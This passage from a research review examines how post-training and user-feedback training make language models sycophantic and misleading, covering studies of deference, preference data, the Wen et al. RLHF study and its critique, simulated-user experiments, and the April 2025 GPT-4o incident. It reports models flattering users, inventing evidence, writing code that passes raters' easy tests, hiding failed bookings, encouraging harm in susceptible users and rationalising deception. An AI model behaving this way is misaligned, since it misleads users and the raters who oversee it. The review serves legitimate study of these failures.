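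Some of this deference is hardly social, because mentioning a letter in the prompt makes a language model more likely to write it. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" gives no information about which option is correct, yet it had at least half the effect of a professor's claim that the answer was B.

Post-training strengthened the deference in three model lineages. In the base models, the user's opinion or a professor's claim raised the log-odds by about 1 more than a bare mention did, which multiplies the odds by 2.7. In the released versions of OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, the added effect was between 2 and 4, which multiplies the odds by about 7 to 55. The models descended from Llama-3.1 stayed close to their base. Yao and colleagues call this deference a product of pretraining because the base models already showed the ranking of sources. The increase after post-training matters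 just as much for a forecast about the size of the effect.

The results were very different when the user objected to an answer the model had already given, saying "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". The three base models with usable results gave up 20% or fewer of their correct answers at nearly every level of firmness, and almost none of those they held most firmly. (OLMo-2's base model was excluded because it stopped answering with a letter in the second turn.) The released assistants gave up more than half of their loosely held correct answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest ones.

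An objection that named another answer had a stronger effect. When the user replied "I think the answer is B", the post-trained models switched on 61% to 100% of the questions they had got right, compared with 12% to 52% when the same sentence came before the question. OLMo-2 gave up all its firmest answers at every stage of post-training. Qwen2.5's assistant was an exception, giving up only about a quarter of its firmest answers and resisting better than its base model.

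If a model treated the user's view as evidence, it would give up weakly held answers much more readily than firm ones. Most of these assistants did not do this when the user named an alternative, and Yao and colleagues reasonably call the result compliance. "Sycophancy" therefore covers two tendencies. Base models already tend to absorb claims, but they mostly lack the tendency to back down in conversation.

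There may be more kinds of sycophancy than these. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) studied three proposed types in 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier given only the models' answers identified the type 57.8% of the time, while the models' internal states separated the types perfectly from the 14th layer onwards. Some of that separation may reflect differences between the situations, but it is another reason not to expect sycophancy to have a single cause.

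### Which stage of training adds what

In Yao and colleagues' study, Tülu-3 is the only lineage that can be followed on the conversational test from the base model through each training stage. Its tendency to back down was highest after supervised fine-tuning, at every level of firmness, and DPO then reduced it. In OLMo-2, the tendency grew after supervised fine-tuning and again after DPO, and was higher still in the released assistant.

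In Tülu-3, imitation of example answers accounts for the whole rise in sycophancy. Preference training reversed part of that rise, but it increased sycophancy in OLMo-2. Shapira and colleagues' condition allows either effect.

Supervised fine-tuning could still pass on the effects of earlier feedback. If some of the example answers came from assistants that had learned to back down, a new model would learn to do the same by imitation. Yao and colleagues can't rule this out because they can't say which ingredient of a recipe produces which behaviour. Developers can also have AI systems, rather than people, make the comparisons used in DPO, so a rise in sycophancy at that stage wouldn't by itself show that human approval was responsible.

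Other studies from 2026 disagree about the stage. Yao and colleagues summarise four of them:

- Gupta and co-authors put misleading cues in front of base models and assistants from five families. They concluded that base models "barely cave" and that later training installs the weakness.
- Blank and co-authors found that backing down under challenge grows mainly at the preference stage.
- Moskvoretskii and co-authors found an internal direction associated with sycophancy very early in the pretraining of OLMo-3, and the finished assistant inherited it unchanged.
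- Genadi and co-authors found that base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters abandon their answers about half the time when someone merely challenges them.

Yao and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to researchers measuring different behaviours and relying on flip rates. This explanation fits Moskvoretskii's result well, because an early internal direction is compatible with a habit of backing down that appears later. It also helps explain Genadi's result, because a small base model that barely prefers its own answer will change it easily, and researchers have tested base models in conversation in several ways.

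It works less well for Gupta's. In Yao and colleagues' tests, base models flipped more often than assistants when the suggestion came with the question, so flip rates alone would have supported the opposite conclusion. The choice of cues or the way the base models were prompted may explain the difference. Blank's finding also conflicts with the Tülu-3 result, though not with the OLMo-2 result, and differences between training recipes are the most likely explanation.

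Yao and colleagues found that putting base models into a chat format neither created nor removed the main effects, and that models with up to 72 billion parameters showed similar patterns of push and firmness. But they tested only multiple-choice answers given without reasoning, in two-turn conversations. An assistant that can reason before it replies might behave differently.

### Deference when the user isn't watching

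A model might defer to users simply because it gives too much weight to whatever is in the prompt, even though sycophancy looks like an attempt to win approval. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested this explanation on two recent Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, and on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra. They took questions the models could answer correctly, added a claim supporting a wrong answer, and varied who made the claim.

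An apparently credible source influenced the models far more than the user did. When the user and the source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answers switched more often to the source's. Still, an unsupported claim influenced the models more when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party.

In another test, the researchers told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false belief affected the models' answers about equally in both cases. If the models had been flattering the user as a deliberate tactic, we'd expect them to stop when the user couldn't see the answer.

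This is good evidence against deliberate flattery, at least on factual questions, but much weaker evidence against feedback training as a cause. Training taught the simulated arm to hover even though the arm probably had no information about its viewers. A model could learn to defer to users in the same way and keep doing so when it gains nothing. Determining whether feedback taught the habit or the model already had it requires a comparison across training stages.

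In the same study, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Sonnet 5, but it was also far less likely to accept a correction from a reliable source. Instructions meant to reduce sycophancy lowered both kinds of updating. A lower sycophancy score is therefore not always an improvement, and a developer who trains only for it could end up with an assistant that resists valid corrections.

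### Agreement in the preference data

Feedback training can amplify agreement only if the feedback favours it. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) checked whether it does in three public collections of human choices: HH-RLHF, the Anthropic data that Sharma and colleagues used; Chatbot Arena, which contains votes by people comparing assistants online; and Community Alignment, which contains choices by raters in five countries. A language model graded how strongly each answer validated the user and whether the user's claim deserved it. Its verdict matched the majority of three researchers on 92% of 299 test cases.

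| Dataset | Preferred answer was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Difference (more − less) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and about 52% of the time in Community Alignment. The HH-RLHF result is close to Sharma and colleagues' estimate, even though they used a different method and adjusted for other qualities of the answers. Both studies point to a modest preference for agreeable answers.

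Much of that preference was also appropriate, because a good answer often agrees when a user says something true. The relevant test of the warnings is what people choose when the user is wrong, and those results vary by dataset. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, the difference was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena therefore gives a strong incentive to flatter, while Community Alignment gives a slight incentive to push back. These incentives seem to depend greatly on who does the rating and what they think they are rating.

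Bhattacharjee and colleagues also describe how sycophancy could arise without any bad judgement by raters. If most users in a dataset make valid claims, raters will correctly reward agreement, and a reward model may learn to reward agreement in general. An assistant trained on that reward could then endorse false claims too. Feedback training would have caused the sycophancy without any rater being fooled. The early warnings mostly described raters who approve of something because they misjudge it, so this case would at best partly confirm those warnings.

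### Causes other than rater approval

Developers can also cause sycophancy through the personality they train a model to have. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite a 2026 *Nature* paper by Ibrahim and co-authors, which showed that training language models to be warm can reduce their accuracy and increase sycophancy. In that case, the cause is the developers' decision to train for warmth, and no rater needs to have approved a false answer. Developers may want a warm assistant because people like one, though, in which case human approval would still be an indirect cause.

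Many developers now have a language model score answers against written criteria, and criteria such as supportiveness or empathy might reward agreement. In a related experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected values likely to have this effect and trained a small Llama model for 1,000 steps on criteria that either emphasised or suppressed them. Emphasising them raised inappropriate agreement by 2.95 percentage points. Because the values were chosen for this purpose, the result shows that the problem can occur, not that it is typical. Values picked at random raised agreement in some cases and lowered it in others.

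They found a larger effect without any training. Across 14 models, placing a user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points. Some of the flattery in deployed assistants may therefore come from what the developer puts in the prompt.

### How much of it feedback training explains

Only a few of these studies compare a model before and after the feedback stage on its own:

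| Study | Model | Behaviour | Change during the feedback stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Claude 2 | Biased praise, repeating a wrong attribution | Rose |
| Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia | A model before and after reinforcement learning | Endorsing a false belief | Rose |
| Yao and colleagues | OLMo-2 | Dropping a correct answer under challenge | Rose |
| Yao and colleagues | Tülu-3 | Dropping a correct answer under challenge | Fell |

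Another relevant comparison, Anthropic's 2022 test, found no change in agreement with users' opinions. The comparisons lean towards the warnings that feedback training would increase sycophancy, but not strongly enough to conclude that it normally does. They measure different behaviours on different scales, so averaging them would be meaningless.

No single percentage of today's sycophancy can be attributed to the predicted mechanism. Post-training explains only part of models' deference to claims in the prompt, because base models already defer and post-training strengthened the tendency in only some model families. Post-training as a whole accounts for most of models' tendency to back down in conversation, but in Tülu-3 the preference stage accounts for none of it. Even where the feedback stage did increase sycophancy, researchers haven't shown how much of the increase came from raters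 who were misled, raters who liked agreement, or a reward model that generalised badly.

The amount of sycophancy also varies widely between finished assistants. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) measured how much a model's expressed support for a claim shifts with the user's apparent belief, using 349 claims and 18 models. A score of 20 means the model moves about a fifth as far as the user does, in log-odds. In conversation, current flagship models ranged from about 0 for Claude Fable 5 to 28 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. At a score of 28, a model that expressed 50% support for a claim to a neutral user would express about 65% to a user who seemed 90% sure of it.

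When the user assigned a task that assumed a doubtful claim was true, the flagships' scores rose to between 17 and 70, and even Claude Fable 5 scored 19. Botas and colleagues didn't study causes. But if these assistants all went through some form of feedback training, as is usual, the spread in scores suggests that how developers do that training matters more than whether they do it.

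## Persuasive wrong answers and the disputed test of whether raters get worse, 2024 to 2026

Early warnings about oversight mostly concerned persuasive wrong answers rather than sycophancy. Testing for them requires questions with known answers, human judges, and the same model before and after feedback training. A 2024 study by Wen and colleagues had all of these and is still the most direct test of the forecast. Critics have since found serious problems with how the researchers trained the models.

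### How the test worked

The study had a reading task and a programming task. In the reading task, a model answered questions about passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), or very roughly 3,700 words. Each question had two options, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. The 35 raters were freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which option was correct. Someone who reads 250 words a minute would get through about a fifth of the passage in that time.

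In the programming task, a model wrote Python programs to solve algorithm problems. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program, and could write and run their own tests. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the benchmark's tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

The researchers paid raters $3 for a correct verdict on the reading task and $1.50 for a wrong one, so raters had good reason to be careful. The researchers had also screened out applicants who blindly agreed with the model, and they didn't tell raters which version of the model had produced an answer.

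Both tasks began with a model of about 7 billion parameters that had learned by imitating examples. The researchers then used reinforcement learning with three different rewards:

- *Reading, task-specific reward.* A reward model learned from people's verdicts on answers with supporting arguments.
- *Reading, general reward.* A reward model learned from Chatbot Arena votes.
- *Programming.* There were too few human judgements to train a reward model, so the researchers studied how their raters worked. Raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. This matched raters' verdicts almost as well as raters matched each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

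### What raters accepted

| Set-up | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Raters approved of the trained models more often, but the models were hardly any more accurate. In Wen and colleagues' results, accuracy fell by 1.8 points with the general reward. Raters did worse than chance with the task-specific reward.

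These figures also imply that, with the general reward, wrong answers got 9.3 of the 9.4 extra approvals per 100 answers. Let A be the share of answers that raters approve, E the share they misjudge and C the share that are correct. A + E counts each approved wrong answer twice and each correct answer once, so A + E − C is twice the share of answers that are wrong but approved. That share therefore rose by (9.4 + 7.4 + 1.8) / 2 = 9.3 points.

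Raters accepted more wrong answers overall, which is stronger evidence than a rise in the false positive rate alone. That rate can rise just because training filters out obvious errors.

The false positive rates come from questions that both versions of the model got wrong, about 100 in each set-up, so harder questions can't explain the increase. Depending on the set-up, between 71% and 90% of raters made more mistakes after the model's training, so a few gullible raters can't explain it either. Raters also put in no less effort. On the reading task they used the full three minutes for both versions, and on the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The programming result is the least certain statistically, because it comes from ten people and is barely significant (p = 0.049).

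"Unsure" verdicts counted as rejections, so some of the increase may come from raters who moved from doubt to mild belief. On the programming task, raters made most of the new mistakes with 75% confidence. On the reading task, more raters were completely confident in wrong answers.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards only for correct answers. Accuracy improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than with the flawed rewards. This suggests that those flawed rewards taught the models to mislead.

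### How the wrong answers convinced people

On the reading task, both versions of the model made up evidence. Before training, the evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and the model might switch from defending one option to defending the other. After training, it argued consistently for its choice and its evidence looked relevant. In one case, it supported a wrong answer about open-access publishing with invented statistics, which the rater cited as a reason to agree. It also quoted real sentences that didn't support its answer, which can fool even a rater who looks them up in the passage.

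This result weakens the case for Leike and colleagues' suggestion that a judge who can't check a short answer should ask for an explanation. In this study every answer came with an explanation, and training made the explanations for wrong answers more convincing. But the researchers didn't compare answers with and without explanations, so we don't know whether raters would have done better without them.

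On the programming task, faulty programs from the trained model could pass all three to five tests that a rater wrote, while those from the earlier version typically failed the first. One of the trained model's programs passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier version's attempt. The trained model's faulty programs also had fewer helper functions and more complex branching, which made them harder to read, and raters who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on their tests.

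A model can learn to give persuasive wrong answers without intending to deceive. Wen and colleagues found that a detector that works almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code did little better than chance on their own model. This result is consistent with a habit the model learned without representing it as deception, although a detector can fail for many reasons.

### What the critics found in the code

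Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, who wrote *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), had planned to build on the study. When they reran its code for the reading task with the general reward, they got a similar result, with the reward rising and accuracy falling slightly. But their trained models each gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting model that Wen and colleagues published already answered B 88.5% of the time.

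The critics traced this to missing text. The code cut each passage to fit a limit of 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. They used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened passages contained enough information to determine the answer, and about 86–88% of questions failed the check. The reward model received the question, the options and the argument, but none of the passage.

The policy usually couldn't determine the right answer, and the reward model couldn't identify it. The policy lost no reward for inventing a quotation, and the persuasiveness of its arguments was one of the few things it could still improve. The policy's accuracy was about 52% before training and 50% after, about the same as guessing. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy didn't improve, but the model could barely do the task, so their finding doesn't show that training made a capable model trade accuracy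 for persuasiveness.

Chandna and colleagues then gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can handle longer texts, and rewrote the prompts so that the policy reasoned before answering. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, along with the reward. Some of that gain may come from learning the answer format, because early in training the model sometimes ran out of space before answering.

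### What the ablation shows

Three changes at once make it hard to tell which one mattered. The critics therefore ran an ablation, an experiment that reverses part of a change to see what that part contributed. They kept the new model and prompts but shortened the policy's passages again and hid them from the reward model:

| Run | Passages | Model and prompts | Accuracy after training | Reward rises while accuracy falls |
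|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original set-up | Shortened for the policy, hidden from the reward model | Original | About 50% | Yes |
| Ablation | Shortened for the policy, hidden from the reward model | New | Little better than guessing | No |
| All three changes | Complete for both | New | 72% | No |

Restoring the passages clearly accounts for most of the gain in accuracy. But the reward hacking was already absent in the ablation, which didn't restore them, so either the newer model or the new prompts must have removed it first. The critics didn't test these separately. They say in their summary that the original reward hacking was "entirely due" to the missing information, but their own ablation contradicts this.

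The ablation also gives little evidence about whether people would be misled. Chandna and colleagues counted a run as reward hacking only if accuracy fell. In the ablation, the reward rose and accuracy hardly moved, which is what we'd expect if a model were learning to sound right without being right. Wen and colleagues' model lost only 1.8 points of accuracy, and the important change was in what raters believed. Chandna and colleagues had no human raters, so they couldn't measure changes in raters' beliefs for any of their models.

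Even the repaired model gave wrong answers 28% of the time, and we don't know how convincing they were. If raters accepted 70% of wrong answers, about the same rate as in the original study, they would accept about 20 wrong answers per 100 from this model, compared with 35 from a model that is wrong half the time. Feedback training could therefore make wrong answers more persuasive and still leave raters with fewer false beliefs, if it also made enough answers correct.

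The critics reran only one of the three set-ups, partly because their computing budget was tight. Each run with full passages needed eight high-end processors for about three days.

### The authors' reply

Wen and colleagues stand by their conclusion. They replied to Chandna and colleagues that truncation is common in popular training software and that, although the largest AI companies may be able to afford training on long texts, many others can't. They had kept the passage from the task-specific reward model because real raters with limited time can't check a long text for every answer. Earlier research on supervising AI had also used judges who couldn't see the passage.

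The point about raters is reasonable, but a rater who can't read everything can still check some things. The raters in this study could search the passage on their screens for a quotation, and judges in the earlier research had help such as a tool that marked whether quotations were genuine. A reward model with neither the passage nor such a tool is at a much greater disadvantage than a hurried person.

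The reply's case for hiding most of the passage from the policy, which rests on truncation, is much weaker than its case for hiding the passage from the reward model. Companies may well shorten long inputs, but a company that wanted a model to answer questions about documents would probably notice if the model couldn't see the relevant part in seven cases out of eight.

The two sides also disagree about disclosure. The critics say the original paper never mentions these features. An appendix table does list the task-specific reward model's inputs, without the passage. But it also omits the passage from the policy's inputs, although the policy saw part of it, so a reader could easily have taken the omission for shorthand.

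Much of the argument is over the word "unintended". Wen and colleagues presented their result as emerging from standard training, unlike experiments in which researchers deliberately build a misleading model. The critics think the set-up was unrealistic enough to belong with those experiments. Both sides use the word to describe what the researchers intended, and neither claims that the model meant to deceive anyone.

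### Which parts of the result survive

Raters did accept more wrong answers after training, and nothing in the critique suggests that Wen and colleagues recorded the raters' verdicts incorrectly. The critique does change the explanation, however. On the reading task, training left the model almost no honest way to earn a reward, so the result shows what feedback training can do when neither the policy nor the reward model has the facts. This supports the mechanism described in the early warnings, but it is poor evidence of how often ordinary training produces it.

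The policy, like its judge, usually lacked the correct answer. It learned to bluff, which is a real problem in language models but a different one from concealing a known fault. Christiano's informed oversight argument and the theory of partial observability describe a somewhat different situation, in which the system has information its judge lacks.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded the reading model only for correct answers, its accuracy did improve, which complicates the critics' explanation. If that run used the same shortened passages, the model could learn something useful from them or from the wording of the options, but rewards based on human judgement did not encourage that learning.

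The increases of about 24 points on the reading task shouldn't be used to estimate the size of the effect in a typical assistant. Chandna and colleagues think those figures are probably much too large, and I see no good reason to disagree.

 The missing text gave the policy every reason to bluff, so their view is the more plausible one.

The programming result holds up better. About a third of the problem descriptions were truncated, and programs were limited to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. These limits less clearly explain why programs would pass a rater's tests but fail the benchmark's. Chandna and colleagues did little work on this task, but say they would be somewhat surprised if truncation explained most of the effect.

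The programming task has a different weakness, because the researchers wrote the reward themselves. They had seen that raters use a few easy tests, so they rewarded programs for passing two easy tests, and the policy learned to write programs that pass easy tests. This shows that a reward with the same blind spot as raters produces work that fools them, but not that a reward model trained on raters' choices would acquire that blind spot.

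### Confident, long and evasive answers

Other research suggests that reward models do pick up some of raters' weaknesses. Wen and colleagues cite work on people approving flawed answers that sound assertive (Hosking and co-authors) or are wordy (Kabir and co-authors). They also cite an experiment by Singhal and co-authors, who trained a model against a reward model fitted to upvotes on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. The model's answers became longer and worse.

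Training can exploit raters' preference for long or confident answers, but that preference doesn't establish that anyone was misled. Wen and colleagues class the Stack Exchange result as a failure that doesn't mislead people. Developers can also push raters to prefer less confident answers, as InstructGPT's frequent hedging showed.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compares a model's misleading language before and after feedback training. After training, more than 80% of the model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. On a benchmark called Marketplace, four kinds of misleading language also became more common: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims, and paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. These results support the direction of change that the early warnings predicted, but counting misleading phrases is less direct than measuring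 whether people believed something false.

### Training a model to change people's minds

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly what happens when persuasion is the goal, by rewarding a model for changing people's minds. This was part of a study with 76,977 British participants, who rated their agreement with a political statement, discussed it with a language model instructed to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again.

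The researchers used more than 56,000 of these conversations to train a reward model that predicted how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, a Llama 3.1 model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model picked the most promising. This made the conversations 2.32 points more persuasive on the 100-point agreement scale, and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.22 percentage points. Training the same models to imitate successful conversations raised accuracy by 4.89 percentage points, with no clear change in persuasion.

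The loss of accuracy was probably a side effect. Models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, and the settings that produced the most claims also tended to produce less accurate ones. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but wasn't more persuasive. A reward for persuasion can therefore reduce accuracy even if false claims are no more persuasive than true ones.

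The drop in accuracy was much larger between two versions of GPT-4o. The March 2025 version was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.53 points lower. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the difference to OpenAI's post-training, but OpenAI hasn't published the details, so we can't tell whether human feedback caused it.

### Why persuasive ability doesn't confirm the forecast

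By 2026, AI systems could persuade people better than human experts could, at least in text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and other universities, compared leading models with several groups of people. The models shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics, researched them in advance and could win cash prizes. In a separate test, a model raised more than three times as much extra money for charity as professional fundraisers did.

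This is weak evidence that the warnings came true, because the researchers told the models to persuade people, whereas the warnings were about systems that learn to mislead without being asked to. The study also didn't compare models before and after feedback training. The 2025 study suggests that much persuasive ability comes from something other than feedback training, because larger models were more persuasive even when all the models were trained to converse in the same way, from examples and without human ratings. The small Llama model already shifted opinions by about 6 points before the persuasion reward raised this to about 9.

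Persuading someone doesn't necessarily mislead them, since a person who changes their view after hearing accurate facts may be better informed. In the 2026 study, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate. The models' average effect also fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

The finding most relevant to feedback training is that people judged accuracy badly. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. True and false claims were about equally persuasive. If paid raters are no better at this, their choices will reward answers that contain many claims, whether or not the claims are true. Raters with time and tools to check claims should do better, and participants in a political chat had not been asked to find errors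 and had no incentive to do so.

The models' advantage also depended on the length and speed of their replies. They averaged 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters wrote about 54 words and took a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the models to human length and speed, the number of factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The researchers changed both together, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. But it suggests that developers could make raters harder to mislead by giving them shorter answers, with fewer claims to check in the time they have.

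## Assistants shaped by users' reactions, 2024 to 2026

Developers have far less control over users than over raters. They can instruct raters, pay them to be careful, shorten the answers they read and compare their verdicts with an expert's, but they can't do this with the people who press the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button in a chat app.

Users may also be rating answers about themselves, such as whether they were right to stop speaking to their sister, which gives them a stake that a rater wouldn't have. Nobody tells them what a thumbs-up should mean, so it may stand for "correct", "kind" or "fast". Nobody can check their ratings either, because the developer has only their side of the story, and they often rate advice before acting on it.

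Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, explain that developers still want this feedback because it is free, reflects what customers like, and can help a model adapt to each person. But they also warn that users often tell the model about their lives, so it can learn tricks that work on people like them. A model in training normally has no information about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general.

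### Why it matters that the model can tell users apart

An invented example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose some users, called susceptible, give a thumbs-up to encouragement of a harmful plan 90% of the time and to good advice 40% of the time. Other users give a thumbs-up to such encouragement 10% of the time and to good advice 80% of the time.

If the model can't tell the two groups apart, it has to treat everyone the same way. Encouragement then earns more approval than good advice only if more than 58% of users are susceptible. If the model can tell them apart, it gains by encouraging the susceptible users however few they are. With 2% of users susceptible, the approval rates are:

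| What the model does | Susceptible users | Other users | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone good advice | 40% | 80% | 79.2% |
| Encourages everyone | 90% | 10% | 11.6% |
| Encourages only susceptible users | 90% | 80% | 80.2% |

The third option raises overall approval by only one point, but training can still find it because it raises approval by 50 points in the affected conversations. A developer who watched only the overall rate would see a slight improvement.

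### Training on simulated users

Williams and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small assistant that had already been through safety training, and had other language models play the users and rate its replies. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings don't come in pairs, so the researchers used a training method that learns from single conversations marked good or bad. In each round they collected conversations with the latest version of the model, trained it on those with especially high or low ratings, and started again. They used about 128,000 opening situations in four settings:

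| Setting | What earned approval | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Supporting the user's wish to do something harmful, such as taking drugs | Encourage the harm |
| Booking a ticket with a faulty tool | Not mentioning the error, which the user couldn't see | Claim that the booking had worked, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on trying something risky | Getting the user to go ahead, since users who did so enjoyed it and rated later replies higher | Leave out the drawbacks |
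| Political questions | Agreeing with the user | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

At the start, the model behaved well in most of these conversations, although it already tended to agree with users about politics and sometimes gave bad advice about risks. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme with more training. The same pattern appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

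The settings match different parts of the early warnings. The booking assistant exploits what the user can't see, like the software installer in Lang and colleagues' theory. The advice setting is closer to influencing the overseer, which Christiano distinguished from exploiting the overseer's mistakes in 2015 and had hoped to rule out. The model's first message changes what the user does, which changes how the user rates the next message. Because the model was trained on ratings from the whole conversation, training could reward it for influencing the person who rated it.

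In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues also varied the share of susceptible users, whose backgrounds suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The other users' backgrounds suggested independence. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harm in conversations with them while still giving the others appropriate advice. It could identify susceptible users from other cues in their backgrounds, without an explicit statement that they were gullible.

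Standard tests mostly did not detect the change. The researchers ran two of Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy tests and a test for toxic language. Even models trained only on susceptible users often scored about the same as before training. When 2% of users were susceptible, there was no difference. This makes sense because a general test has few of the cues that trigger the behaviour.

Two attempts to prevent the problem had limited success. Mixing in safety data, even as much as 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though it improved the test scores. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better. In the booking setting, though, the assistant stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead learned to discourage users from booking, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at the destination,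 and the filter was less likely to catch this.

The researchers also asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before it replied to a user. It nearly always justified harmful replies as good for the user and was often willing to deceive them for their supposed benefit. This is closer to deliberate deception than anything the robot arm or the early summarisers did. But a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, and Williams and colleagues drew no firm conclusion about intent. They suggested that training rewarded the behaviour and the model then produced reasons to fit it.

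This experiment is good evidence for the direction of the effect, because it compares the same model before and after training and the change is large. It doesn't show how large the effect would be in a real product, because the researchers wrote the instructions that made simulated users reward harmful replies and chose settings where they expected trouble. They admit that the advice setting is unrealistic, but argue that their results matter if even a small share of real users give feedback like this. That argument is reasonable, but nobody has measured that share.

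Their experiments had no real users, because repeatedly retraining a model on vulnerable people's reactions would be expensive and possibly unethical. They instead cite Wen and colleagues' experiment with real raters and call its results a conservative estimate for users. That argument has weakened since critics found that the models in the reading task were missing most of the text.

Williams and colleagues also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm, reported in 2023, involved some of the few companies publicly known to train on user feedback. They think the training could have contributed. If so, it was affecting users well before 2025, but nobody has shown that it caused those replies.

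### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case in a major product came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

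OpenAI released the update over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night staff changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines several reward signals, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

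A change in weights can have a large effect. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 1.5 points higher. If thumbs have a weight of 20%, the honest answer leads by 0.5 points overall. The two answers tie at 40%, and at 50% the flattering answer leads by 0.25. If a model that flatters 20% of the time is trained at a strength of 5 in the formula from the first section, a thumbs weight of 20% would reduce flattery to about 2%, and a weight of 50% would raise it to about 47%. OpenAI hasn't published its real weights, so these numbers only illustrate the mechanism.

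Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving a small group of users the new version and comparing their reactions with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

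OpenAI's first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and promises to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help when users later discover that the advice was bad, but not when they never find out. In the second post, OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let behavioural problems block a release even when user ratings are good. It added that it had not fully recognised how many people relied on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

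### What the GPT-4o case says about cause

OpenAI's account makes users' approval a likely cause of the sycophancy but doesn't isolate it, because the company changed several things at once. OpenAI described its explanation as an "early assessment". Neither post compares the update with a version that had every change except the thumbs signal, or gives a rate of sycophancy before and after. It's also unclear how new the signal was, because the first post describes learning from thumbs ratings as part of how OpenAI normally trains its models.

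The comment about the primary reward signal complicates the case for the early warnings. OpenAI doesn't say what that signal consisted of. If it came from paid raters, their approval was restraining the flattery that users' approval encouraged. The episode would then support a narrower warning about quick reactions from users, not the general claim that training on approval makes models mislead people.

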